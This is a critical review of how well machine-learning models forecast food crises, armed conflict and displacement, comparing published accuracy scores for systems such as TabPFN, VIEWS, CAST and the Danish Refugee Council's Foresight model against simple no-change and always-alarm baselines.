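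In the last survey, their models were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the rule at the lower of two hunger thresholds, but they usually found fewer of the hungry communities. Only one model, a logistic regression, beat the rule on both precision and sensitivity, and it used a much older and simpler technique than the others.

At the higher threshold, where nearly 40% or more of households had run out of food, a random forest using satellite data made 192 correct alarms and 283 false ones. The neighbour rule made 469 correct alarms and 1,094 false ones. A larger share of the random forest's alarms were correct (40% against 30%), but the rule found more than twice as many cases of hunger.

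Between the first two surveys, which Lentz and colleagues used, predicting that each community's status would stay the same was right 82% of the time at the lower threshold. The measure of hunger differs, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that much of Malawi's hunger was predictable without a model. Tomes and colleagues conclude that where the same areas go hungry repeatedly, responding may be harder than predicting. This may be less true of countries where crises shift from area to area.

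### The largest test

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both main classification systems. The dataset has 83 inputs, including rainfall, prices, conflict and displacement, for districts in 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. Outcome data cover fewer countries, with FEWS NET phases available for 28 and IPC phases for 49. The IPC figure includes countries classified under the Cadre Harmonisé, the IPC's counterpart in West Africa and the Sahel.

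They forecast three outcomes three, six and nine months ahead: whether a district would be in Phase 3 or worse (crisis occurrence), whether it would be in Phase 4 or worse (emergency occurrence), and whether a crisis there would begin or worsen (crisis escalation).

To imitate real use, the researchers fitted each model to the data before a certain date, scored it on the next four months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. Within each training period, they held back three shorter stretches to choose the model's settings, so that the test months could not influence the choice. This is called nested cross-validation. They filled gaps in the economic data before splitting it by date, so some of the filled values may reflect later observations, but they expect the effect to be minor.

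The models predicted crisis occurrence satisfactorily, but not emergencies or escalations. Those two outcomes each made up less than 5% of cases in half of the test periods, which left the models few examples. The researchers ran this first test without past phases as inputs, then continued with only crisis occurrence. But an aid agency usually knows which districts are already in crisis. Anticipatory action depends on knowing where a crisis will start or deepen, which these models couldn't reliably predict.

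To predict crisis occurrence, Machefer and colleagues added the latest known phase to the models' inputs and compared the models with a no-change forecast. The two leading models were TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many other tables of data, and HistXGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. "Changing areas" are those whose crisis status changed at least once. The results are for forecasts made three months ahead.

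| Classification and areas | Measure | TabPFN | HistXGBoost | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC, all areas | Accuracy | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| IPC, changing areas | Accuracy | 78% | 76% | 74% |
| IPC, changing areas | F1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| FEWS NET, all areas | Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| FEWS NET, changing areas | F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Machefer and colleagues write that all models outperform the no-change forecast, but their figures support this only for the IPC. For FEWS NET, TabPFN only tied on accuracy, and both models had a lower F1 in the changing areas. For the IPC, TabPFN eliminated about 19% of the no-change forecast's errors across all areas, or (87 − 84) / (100 − 84). FEWS NET's analysts eliminated about 8%, but they had to predict the exact phase, and their forecasts covered different areas and years. Machefer and colleagues did not score the analysts' projections,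 so their study can't show whether models or analysts forecast better.

The models look stronger on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none). Lower is better. In the changing areas under FEWS NET, TabPFN scored 0.14 and the no-change forecast 0.20. As Machefer and colleagues acknowledge, this measure favours forecasts that give probabilities, because the no-change forecast is always completely certain. It was right about 80% of the time in these areas. If it had given each of its answers an 80% chance instead of 100%, its Brier score would have been

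0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The adjustment would remove about two-thirds of TabPFN's advantage without adding any information about individual districts. Under the IPC, the same adjustment improves the no-change score from 0.26 to about 0.19, still behind TabPFN's 0.16.

The IPC results may also overstate how well both the models and the no-change forecast perform. The dataset, described in *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset for comprehensive analysis* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2025), repeats each IPC phase for every month in which the assessment was valid, so the phase three months ahead may sometimes be a copy of the present one.

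### High scores and permanent crises

The models scored best in countries that are nearly always in crisis. Machefer and colleagues scored the models by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity as the cut-off for an alarm varies. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ranks districts at random scores about the base rate, the share of cases that are crises. The rank correlation between a country's base rate and its PR-AUC was above 0.92 for the IPC and 0.56 for FEWS NET.

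A useful baseline for the models is a warning system that always raises an alarm everywhere. Its sensitivity is 1 and its precision equals the base rate, *b*, so its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). The last column below gives this F1 for the base rates that Machefer and colleagues report for HistXGBoost's test cases.

| Country and classification | Base rate | PR-AUC | Model's F1 | F1 of an alarm everywhere |
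|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, IPC | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| South Sudan, IPC | 94.8% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Afghanistan, IPC | 90.7% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Nigeria, IPC | 9.2% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Nigeria, FEWS NET | 6.5% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Chad, IPC | 6.8% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The near-perfect scores for Haiti and South Sudan are almost no evidence of skill, because predicting a crisis everywhere scores about as well. Even the small differences overstate the model's skill, because the researchers chose each country's cut-off in hindsight, and the best cut-off can never score worse than predicting a crisis everywhere. Afghanistan's PR-AUC is much higher under the IPC than under FEWS NET, largely because the IPC data begin in 2017 and cover a period of frequent crises.

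The model's IPC score for Nigeria is weak despite more than 11,000 test cases. An F1 of 0.46 could mean, for instance, that the model missed 54% of crises and that 54% of its alarms were false. More data might not help, since Machefer and colleagues found that scores depended mainly on the base rate, not the amount of data. Yet the model's PR-AUC in Nigeria is nearly five times the base rate, so it distinguishes between districts far better there than in Haiti. A donor who compared only F1 scores would wrongly trust the model more in Haiti.

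According to the Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) trained its own model on three years of data and tested it on 2025 data, across 52 countries. For current conditions, the model's sensitivity was 92.9%, its precision 0.61 and its accuracy 0.55. For predictions three months ahead, the figures were 87.4%, about 0.7 and 0.63.

The three figures for current conditions can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no forecasts. Let *b* again be the share of cases that were crises. The model caught 0.929*b* and missed 0.071*b*. A precision of 0.61 means about 0.64 false alarms for every correct one, or 0.594*b* in total. If the accuracy is 0.55, the errors add up to 45% of all cases:

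0.071*b* + 0.594*b* = 0.45, so *b* ≈ 0.68

But then false alarms would make up about 40% of all cases, when only 32% were not crises. The accuracy figure may measure something else, such as whether the model predicted the exact phase, or it may be an average across countries.

The F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity, avoids this problem. It equals 5 × precision × sensitivity / (4 × precision + sensitivity), and the reported 0.84 agrees with the reported precision and sensitivity. A model that always predicted a crisis would also score 0.84 if about 51% of cases were crises. IFPRI doesn't report the share of cases that were crises, but it was 40% in the IPC data that Machefer and colleagues used. If the share were the same in IFPRI's data, always predicting a crisis would score 0.77, and IFPRI's model would have some skill, though much less than 0.84 suggests.

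Its precision also seems to have fallen as the test became harder. IFPRI's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* (2025) reports that an earlier version had a sensitivity of 94.1% and that 77.5% of the cases it predicted occurred within three to 12 months.

### Why conflict carries so little weight

Conflict contributes less to the IFPRI model's forecasts than weather and food prices do, which the Food Security Portal calls surprising. Machefer and colleagues found a similar pattern and tested what it means. They measured each input's importance with SHAP, a method that divides each forecast among the inputs according to how much each one raised or lowered it.

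They then estimated causal effects separately. They defined a shock as a month in which an input was at least one standard deviation worse than usual for that district, for example because there was far more fighting. The effect of a shock is the average of

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

where *Y*(1) is whether the district would be in crisis three months after a shock, and *Y*(0) is whether it would be in crisis without one. Nobody can observe both, so the researchers combined two models, one predicting crises from the surrounding conditions and the other predicting how likely the shock was. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided that they haven't overlooked an important common cause. The effects below are in percentage points.

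| Input | Importance | Effect on IPC crises | Effect on FEWS NET crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | none detected | could not be estimated |
| INFORM Risk Index (a yearly country rating) | 2.05 | could not be estimated | could not be estimated |
| Rainfall deficit | 1.63 | +1.9 | none detected |
| Number of people displaced by conflict | 0.88 | could not be estimated | could not be estimated |
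| Food price spike | 0.59 | +1.0 | none detected |
| Soil moisture deficit | 0.41 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Conflict events (ACLED database) | 0.35 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Drought events | 0.24 | none detected | +4.6 |
| Conflict events (UCDP database) | 0.16 | +4.9 | +3.4 |

Conflict events in the UCDP database have the lowest importance of any input but the largest detected effect on IPC crises. Their importance is low because a model that forecasts crisis occurrence mainly has to separate places that are usually in crisis from places that usually aren't, and slow-moving inputs do this well. A country at war has a large displaced population every month, so once the model includes that number, data on this month's battles adds little to the forecast. A causal estimate instead needs an input that changes within the same district while other conditions stay similar.

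A predictor's importance in a model is therefore a poor guide to what to fix. The number of displaced people is a useful predictor partly because war causes both displacement and hunger, and removing people from the register would not reduce hunger. Reliance on cheaper food or smaller meals also predicts a crisis well, but it is a symptom of hunger.

The causal estimates need caution too. An effect that could not be estimated may still exist. High food prices may well cause hunger over several years, but the method can't detect this if prices barely vary within a district. The effects of rainfall and price spikes appear only in the IPC data, which weakens the claim by Machefer and colleagues that weather is the one area where importance and causal effect agree. The IPC effects are also small, and a hidden factor that made both the shock and the crisis about 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely could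 explain them away. The result for conflict events is firmer because it appears in both systems and both databases. An aid agency can't stop the fighting, but it can use this finding to decide when to send food.

### Speed, cost and coverage

These models can be useful even if they don't predict better than analysts. Surveys and expert meetings take time, staff and money, whereas a fitted model can be rerun whenever new data arrive. *CERES*, for instance, produces weekly probabilities of Phase 3, 4 and 5 conditions 90 days ahead in 43 countries, while FEWS NET publishes three full outlooks a year. But frequent updates don't show that a model is accurate. When CERES appeared in March 2026, it had been checked only against four past crises, which its developer had selected for their complete data, and not on forecasts made in advance.

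A stronger argument for machine learning is that it could produce usable estimates where analysts have made no recent assessment. When Machefer and colleagues removed the latest known phase from the inputs, the scores of the models that can handle missing data fell by at most seven percentage points. Scores also stayed stable for forecasts three to nine months ahead. Yanyan Liu, who leads the work at IFPRI, describes its model as complementary to the IPC and FEWS NET, and useful in conflict areas "where we cannot send people to go".

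Researchers can score a model only where an assessment exists, which limits this argument. Places that nobody can reach may differ from those in the test, and the model's error there is unknown. The models will also tend to miss hunger that the analysts' classifications miss. They can fill gaps between assessments cheaply, but if the assessments stopped, researchers could not retrain the models on recent crises or check them.

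Large language models may improve the inputs to forecasts. *AI and Global Food Security*, by Curtis, Swanson and Welsh, describes ZeroHungerAI, a World Bank project that uses them to turn local news into frequent indicators of food insecurity, but gives no forecast scores for it. Balashankar and colleagues used 2018 software that correctly identified about 90% of causal statements in a check of 50 articles. Current language models should read news far better, and they can work in local languages as well as English. The scores in this section come from older or smaller systems, so they don't show what today's best models could do. A fair test would give a language model only the information available on the forecast date and compare its score on deteriorations with those of the analysts and a no-change forecast.

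## Can models predict the outbreak of violence?

Models predict fairly well where recent violence will continue or return, but are much worse at predicting where it will break out after a long peace. Forecasts of displacement and hunger inherit these errors because violence is a major cause of both. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) cites UN figures showing that at least 79.5 million people worldwide had fled their homes by 2019, most of them because of armed conflict. Some displacement models use conflict forecasts as inputs. According to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is also developing a fund for food crises that would use these forecasts.

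### Three forecasting systems

| System | What it predicts | Where | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Number of deaths in armed conflict | Countries worldwide, and grid squares in Africa and the Middle East | Up to 36 months |
| CAST | Number of violent events | Countries and provinces worldwide | Six periods of four weeks |
| Mueller and Rauh's model | Probability that violence will break out | Over 190 countries | One month, three months or a year |

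PRIO and Uppsala University run VIEWS, the Violence Early Warning System, which combines the forecasts of several models every month. The models are trained on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) records of deaths in armed conflict. VIEWS originally forecast only the probability that deaths would exceed a set level. The *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) added the expected number of deaths, which helps users distinguish a likely skirmish from a likely war. PRIO cannot extend its half-degree grid worldwide without rewriting much of its software, so in a country such as Myanmar VIEWS forecasts a national total but not where the deaths will occur. The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but PRIO rarely learns what for, because this is politically sensitive.

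ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, released the Conflict Alert System (CAST) in March 2023. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of battles, explosions and other remote attacks, and acts of violence against civilians. A battle without casualties counts as much as one that kills hundreds. The model uses data on recent violence, the activity of armed groups, peace agreements, population, infant mortality and political institutions. It makes separate forecasts for each province, each country and the world, then adjusts them so that they add up. For May 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 14,583 events worldwide.

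ACLED updates CAST every week and publishes the accuracy of earlier forecasts alongside the new ones, which FEWS NET and the IPC do not do. It also gives a high and a low scenario for each place, based mainly on how wrong the model would have been there in the past. This works best where violence has fluctuated. The stated uncertainty is smallest where an outbreak would be most surprising. In a province that has been peaceful since 2018, when CAST's data begin, past errors will be tiny, so the high scenario will probably be close to zero.

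Mueller and Rauh's model uses more than four million articles from three newspapers and two news services. An algorithm sorts words that tend to occur together into 30 groups, or topics. One group contains "terrorist" and "kill", and another contains "export" and "tariff". The algorithm then calculates how much of a country's news each month concerns each topic. A random forest combines these shares with the number of months since the country's last death in armed conflict, since its last month with at least 50 such deaths, and since its last month with at least 500.

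### Recent violence and long peace

Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever armed conflict kills anyone in a country after at least a month without such deaths. The monthly risk of an outbreak is close to 40% just after violence stops, then falls to about 0.5% after two years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks occur within two years of earlier violence, a pattern that researchers call the conflict trap.

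A model can therefore score well by flagging countries already known to be dangerous. Mueller and Rauh use the term "hard problem" for predicting outbreaks in countries with no recent violence. They tested forecasts for 2005–2020 on countries that had gone ten years without a conflict death, using only information from before each forecast month.

Their measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the share of peaceful months with a false alarm. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month with an outbreak than to a randomly chosen month without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

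| Inputs | AUC, all cases | AUC, after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Past violence is nearly useless for predicting the hard cases, but news still helps. There are few of these outbreaks, so the AUC of 0.79 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.86. For forecasts a year ahead, the AUC was 0.96 for all cases and 0.73 for the hard ones.

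Part of the overall score may come from news of killings, which is just another record of violence. That explanation is less convincing for the hard outbreaks, which occurred in countries with no recorded deaths for ten years. Declining coverage of a topic can also be a useful signal, as newspapers wrote less about trade and the economy before outbreaks in general. Before the hard ones, the share of news about terrorism was almost double its usual level.

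An AUC of 0.79 is impressive for such a difficult task, but an aid agency relying on the model would still get mostly false alarms. In 10,000 months in long-peaceful countries, there would be about 20 outbreaks. A model with this AUC might flag 60% of the outbreaks and raise a false alarm in 20% of the other months, giving 12 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 0.6%. That is three times better than choosing months at random, but still more than 160 false alarms for every correct one.

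Mueller and Rauh added data on political institutions, conflicts in neighbouring countries, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities, but none of it consistently improved forecasts based on news and past violence. Commodity prices are another example of a plausible cause that predicts poorly, since they feature heavily in research on the causes of war.

A model that uses only past violence can outperform one that uses more kinds of data. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the location and timing of earlier violence. It had higher average precision, a measure much like PR-AUC, than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used political and economic data. But HydraNet's average precision fell from about 0.6 to below 0.25 by the end of its forecast window, and its errors on other measures rose sharply after the first year. *The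 geometry of conflict* (2026), which tests another model based on past patterns of deaths, suggests that even 12 months is probably too far ahead to forecast reliably how violence will change. Forecasts for three years ahead may still identify dangerous countries, but they are of little use for predicting when fighting will start or escalate.

### The VIEWS prediction challenges

The VIEWS team has run two contests for conflict forecasters. In the first, researchers predicted changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models, including sophisticated ones, did worse than a forecast of no change. Some did better, which PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* takes as evidence that changes in violence are partly predictable months ahead, though probably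 only up to a limit.

In the second contest, in 2023/24, teams had to give probabilities for the number of deaths each month in conflicts involving a government. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. They could forecast deaths for every country, for grid squares in Africa and the Middle East, or both. The main test covered July 2024 to June 2025 and allowed data only up to April 2024, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. The teams also submitted forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023.

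Hegre and colleagues wanted probabilities because a single number doesn't show the risk of a major war. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an expected toll of 1.2, but they call for different preparations. No one dies in state-based conflict in 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-square-months, so the best single guess for a peaceful place is nearly always about zero.

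The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, *y* is the actual number, and **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The score is zero for a perfect forecast and grows as the forecast puts more probability further from the actual number. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

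Hegre and colleagues published these scores for simple benchmarks at country level, where lower is better:

| Benchmark | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 87 | 121 | 54 | 57 |
| Same number as in the last known month | 86 | 131 | 679 | 158 |
| Any of the country's last 12 monthly totals, equally likely | 77 | 124 | 50 | 49 |
| Random monthly totals from any country in the past 20 years | 87 | 120 | 53 | 56 |

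On average, the best benchmark was the one based on a country's own last 12 months. But in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and war continued in Ethiopia, the best was the random draw, which gives Ukraine and Iceland the same forecast. Recent history was misleading that year because fighting had subsided in Afghanistan and Yemen while deaths rose elsewhere.

Forecasts that repeated the last known month had very large errors in 2023. They assumed that every month would be like October 2022, which must have had far more deaths than a typical month of 2023 to produce errors that large. The most likely explanation is the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, which ended with a peace agreement in November 2022.

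Hegre and colleagues left the final ranking of the entries to a later article, so the benchmark scores don't show how many teams did better. One team reports its own results in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025). Its models, which combine many decision trees, beat the benchmarks for grid squares, but only by small absolute margins.

Even a clear winner might predict outbreaks poorly. In an earlier version of their article, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) describe two entries that cannot predict a new conflict because they base each country's forecast on its own past death tolls. They add that one of these would probably do well if the 12-month benchmark did. By contrast, *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) presents a model in which countries move between states such as peace and conflict with estimated probabilities, so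 a peaceful country always has some chance of war.

The CRPS does little to reward such warnings. Suppose that a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people in a month. A forecaster who gives exactly these odds scores 1 if peace holds (10,000 × 0.01²) and 9,801 if war breaks out (10,000 × 0.99²). One who predicts no deaths scores 0 or 10,000. Their expected scores are

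0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,801 = 99 for the forecaster who warns

0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for the forecaster who predicts no deaths

A perfectly calibrated warning improves the expected score by only 1%. The contest also used a form of the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to the range containing the actual outcome. The same warning would improve that expected score by about 18%. Anyone choosing a model for early warning should therefore give the logarithmic score more weight than the contest did.

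Large wars also dominate average errors. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tests a new model against VIEWS on the 12 months to July 2025, when UCDP recorded 57,166 deaths in Ukraine, 10,506 in Sudan, and none in about 60% of countries. A model that predicted deaths in Ukraine slightly better could outscore one that predicted a small new conflict elsewhere.

### Forecasts before sudden violence

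Mueller and Rauh describe four cases that illustrate their model's errors. The model missed the violence in Belarus in August 2020, then sharply raised its estimate of the risk there because the country now had a recent history of conflict. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose during a political crisis in 2014, when soldiers fired shots in an apparent coup attempt. UCDP recorded no outbreak, so this counts as a false alarm, although the danger was real. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk stayed high for a long time before violence began. These warnings would have been useful for long-term preparation, but not for deciding which month to send supplies.

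The war that began in Sudan in April 2023 would be a revealing test, because VIEWS was already publishing forecasts and ACLED had launched CAST the month before. *The geometry of conflict* compares its model with the forecasts VIEWS had published for January to June 2023, but the scores are averaged over Africa and the Middle East, so they can't show whether either model predicted fighting in Khartoum.

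Sudan also shows a gap in Mueller and Rauh's definition of the hard problem, which covers only outbreaks after a long peace. Conflict in Darfur and elsewhere had killed people in Sudan for years, so a model that gave the country a high risk would have deserved little credit. It was harder to predict that the army and its paramilitary allies would turn on each other in the capital. The same applies to Ukraine, where fighting in the east had continued since 2014. Both wars were escalations on a scale that recent death tolls gave little reason to expect. For aid agencies, failing to foresee such an escalation can be worse than missing a small new conflict.

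### How much should anyone expect?

In *Predicting armed conflict*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) conclude that prediction is possible only within a very limited scope. According to the University of Konstanz's *Essay in Science on conflict prediction*, their reasons are that history is fundamentally complex and that the data are limited in quality and availability.

Better data could overcome the second problem but not the first. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) discusses the uprisings in Tunisia and in Dara'a, Syria, whose triggers nobody could have foreseen. A street vendor in Tunisia set himself on fire, and police in Dara'a arrested boys for anti-government graffiti. Thousands of similar incidents elsewhere have not led to uprisings, so even a complete record of events might not show which one would start a war.

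Forecasters can accept this and still defend their work, because a model can rank countries by risk without identifying the trigger in advance. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017) go further in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, treating forecasts as part of what makes research on war useful to governments. Some evidence suggests that the rankings stay accurate for years. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* compares forecasts that researchers made in 2011 with events from 2010 to 2018. It finds the forecasts reasonably accurate, and more so for major wars than for minor conflicts. But they missed some important regional shifts, as one would expect from Cederman and Weidmann's argument.

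Mueller and Rauh show how a government could use such a ranking. Intervening to prevent a conflict is worthwhile if

risk of an outbreak × chance that the intervention works × damage avoided > cost of intervening

If an outbreak does $100 billion of damage, and a month of prevention costs $1 billion and works a quarter of the time, prevention is worthwhile only when the monthly risk exceeds 1 / (0.25 × 100), or 4%. The model's best cut-off on past data was 4.7%. If prevention works only 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 20%. The usual risk after ten peaceful years is about 0.2% a month, so it would have to rise twentyfold to justify even the more effective intervention.

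The damage estimate is too high for a typical outbreak. Mueller and Rauh support it with the Syrian civil war, which cost the country $226 billion in lost output by 2016, yet their model counts a single death as an outbreak. If the average outbreak did $10 billion of damage, the threshold would be 40%, which the model would not often reach in a peaceful country. They found that a version of the model for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths performs about as well, but it also uses the current number of deaths, so it can partly rely on violence that has already begun.

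Still, the reasoning supports the forecasters, because drawing up contingency plans or storing supplies nearby costs far less than a billion dollars a month. These measures can be worthwhile even when the risk of violence is much lower, if they would prevent enough harm. Ranking countries by risk is good enough for deciding which ones need such plans, but it is a much weaker basis for releasing money in a particular month.

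### Language models as conflict forecasters

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests whether large language models can forecast conflict, and compares forecasts based only on their training with forecasts made after they receive recent data and news. The models predicted whether violence would escalate, ease, continue or remain absent, and how many people would die. The tests covered the Horn of Africa, the Middle East and other conflict-prone regions from 2020 to 2024.

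A language model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so by itself it cannot detect a crisis that began last week. Its knowledge is also uneven across conflict zones, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) discusses these gaps. Supplying current reports can fill some of them, but not where journalists and aid workers can't report.

Tests on past wars can also overstate a language model's skill. The training text of a model from 2024 may include accounts of how a war in 2022 began and ended, so the model can give the right answer without forecasting anything. Instructing it to ignore later events doesn't reliably prevent this. The conflict trap also makes high accuracy easy to achieve, because a model that always predicted violence in Somalia and peace in Botswana would usually be right.

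Today's models are much more capable than those available in early 2025, so their forecasts may be considerably better. Researchers could test this by collecting a language model's forecasts before the events, as the VIEWS challenge required of its entrants. They could then score the forecasts separately for long-peaceful countries and for sudden escalations.

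## Can models predict how many people will flee?

About half the forecasts from the best-documented displacement model come within 10% of a country's total number of displaced people, mainly because most of those people had fled before the forecast year began. The model has predicted changes in that total poorly. It did not predict the mass flight from Ukraine in 2022 or from Sudan in 2023, and it forecast a rise for 2025, when global displacement fell for the first time in a decade.

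### How Foresight works

The Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation active in about 40 countries, built the Foresight model with IBM and has used it since 2020. It forecasts how many people from a given country will be living in displacement at the end of each of the next one to three years. The total includes refugees and asylum seekers abroad as well as people displaced within the country. The council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) covers 26 countries.

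*An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) describes the system, which collects 148 indicators from 18 open sources on the economy, security, government, the environment and society. The displacement totals come from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, and the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC). Some indicators are several years out of date, so the system forecasts their values up to the present from their past values and uses those forecasts as data on current conditions.

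An algorithm then fits gradient-boosted trees, the technique that HistXGBoost uses to predict hunger crises. It fits a separate function for each number of years ahead, *h*:

*ŷₕ* = *fₕ*(*x*)

Here *x* stands for the country's indicators and *ŷₕ* is the forecast total. The system also gives a range around each forecast, but Nair and colleagues had too little data to test whether outcomes fall inside the ranges as often as they should.

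Users can also explore scenarios, such as a 5% increase in conflict. The trees gave unreliable answers when the researchers altered their inputs, so the scenario tool uses a simpler linear model to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1% change in conditions:

scenario forecast = original forecast × (1 + elasticity × change in conditions)

With an elasticity of 0.4, for instance, 5% more conflict would raise a forecast of 1,000,000 displaced people to 1,020,000. The builders used an estimate from 25 countries where a country's own data gave no statistically significant elasticity, as for some conditions in Afghanistan and Myanmar. The tool suits scenarios in which an existing war gradually worsens, but it handles new wars poorly because even a large percentage increase on almost no conflict is still very little conflict.

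### Foresight against a no-change forecast

The builders measure accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the actual total, as a percentage of the actual total. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020) gives their results for two countries, from tests on past years:

| Country and forecast | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
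|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, no change | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar, Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar, no change | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

The error of the no-change forecast also shows how much the total changed. Afghanistan's total changed by about 7% in a typical year, and Foresight's error was almost the same size, so the model was hardly more accurate than repeating last year's figure. In Myanmar, Foresight's error was 46% smaller than the no-change error one year ahead, but only 10% smaller three years ahead. Extending the one-year test to 2019 made the model look better relative to the no-change forecast in Afghanistan (an 8% error against 11.2% for no change) and slightly worse in Myanmar (10% against 15.4%).

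The longer period includes 2017, when close to a million Rohingya, a persecuted minority, fled Myanmar. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Foresight would have missed this. An outside review, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020), had found the model mainly applicable to protracted displacement, where data are good and conditions change slowly. It advised against using the model for sudden crises, real-time decisions or targeting aid.

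Nair and colleagues also compared Foresight with the figures in humanitarian response plans, which draw on experts in each country. Foresight was closer in 9 of the 13 countries whose plans gave a number. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two were equally accurate, Foresight would still be closer in at least 9 of the 13 about 13% of the time.

The most quoted accuracy figure comes from the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023). Across 188 forecasts, the average error was 19%, and half the forecasts were less than 10% off. A few very large errors raised the average. The report doesn't compare these errors with those of a forecast that assumes no change. Most of the 188 forecasts must also have been made retrospectively for past years, since Foresight, the council's model, covered only two countries when it entered use in 2020.

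Percentage errors understate the worst failures. A forecast that is too low cannot be more than 100% wrong, however many people it misses, and about 60% of Foresight's forecasts were too low. For 2022, the model forecast 0.94 million displaced Ukrainians, but the Council later estimated 13.8 million. This 93% error adds only about half a percentage point to an average over 188 forecasts.

### Totals and movements

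Statisticians call the number of displaced people at one moment the stock, and the number of movements over a period the flow. IDMC's *2026 Global report on internal displacement* (2026) tracks both within countries. Its stock is a snapshot at the end of the year. Its flow counts every forced movement, so a person who flees three times adds three to the flow but at most one to the stock. Leaving aside births, deaths and changes in legal status,

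stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + newly displaced people − people who return

Foresight forecasts the stock, which is the total number of displaced people. Suppose a country begins the year with 5 million displaced people, the model forecasts 5.1 million for the end of the year, and the actual total is 5.5 million. The forecast is off by 400,000, or 7% of the actual total, which would put it in the more accurate half of the Council's forecasts. But the model predicted an increase of 100,000 when the actual increase was 500,000, so it missed 80% of the rise.

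Even a perfect forecast of the total number of displaced people can miss large movements. If a million people flee and another million go home, the total stays the same and a no-change forecast is exactly right, but aid agencies have two million people to help. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), almost 5.4 million people fled across borders in 2025, yet the world's total fell by about the same number because 14.7 million refugees and internally displaced people returned. About 950,000 people fled Sudan that year, while 3.6 million Sudanese returned to the country or to their home areas within it.

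The Council states in its technical notes that it does not forecast new displacement, but it is less careful in its publicity. DevelopmentAid (2025) reports the forecast for 2025 and 2026 as 6.7 million people driven from their homes. That figure is the expected net increase in the number of people living in displacement, so the number forced to flee would be higher by however many returned.

The number of people already displaced is itself uncertain. At the end of 2025, IDMC counted 68.7 million people displaced within their own countries by conflict. UNHCR counted 64.2 million, partly because it includes only those it protects or assists. The 4.5 million gap is larger than the worldwide increase Foresight had forecast for that year.

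### Past forecasts and what happened

The table scores three of the Council's forecasts by the change they predicted and by the percentage error in the total.

| Forecast | Predicted change | Actual change | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 2023 | +0.08 million | about +6.1 million | 56% |
| All countries in the model, 2023 | +1.9 million | about +6 million | about 4% |
| World, 2025 | +4.2 million | −5.4 million | about 8% |

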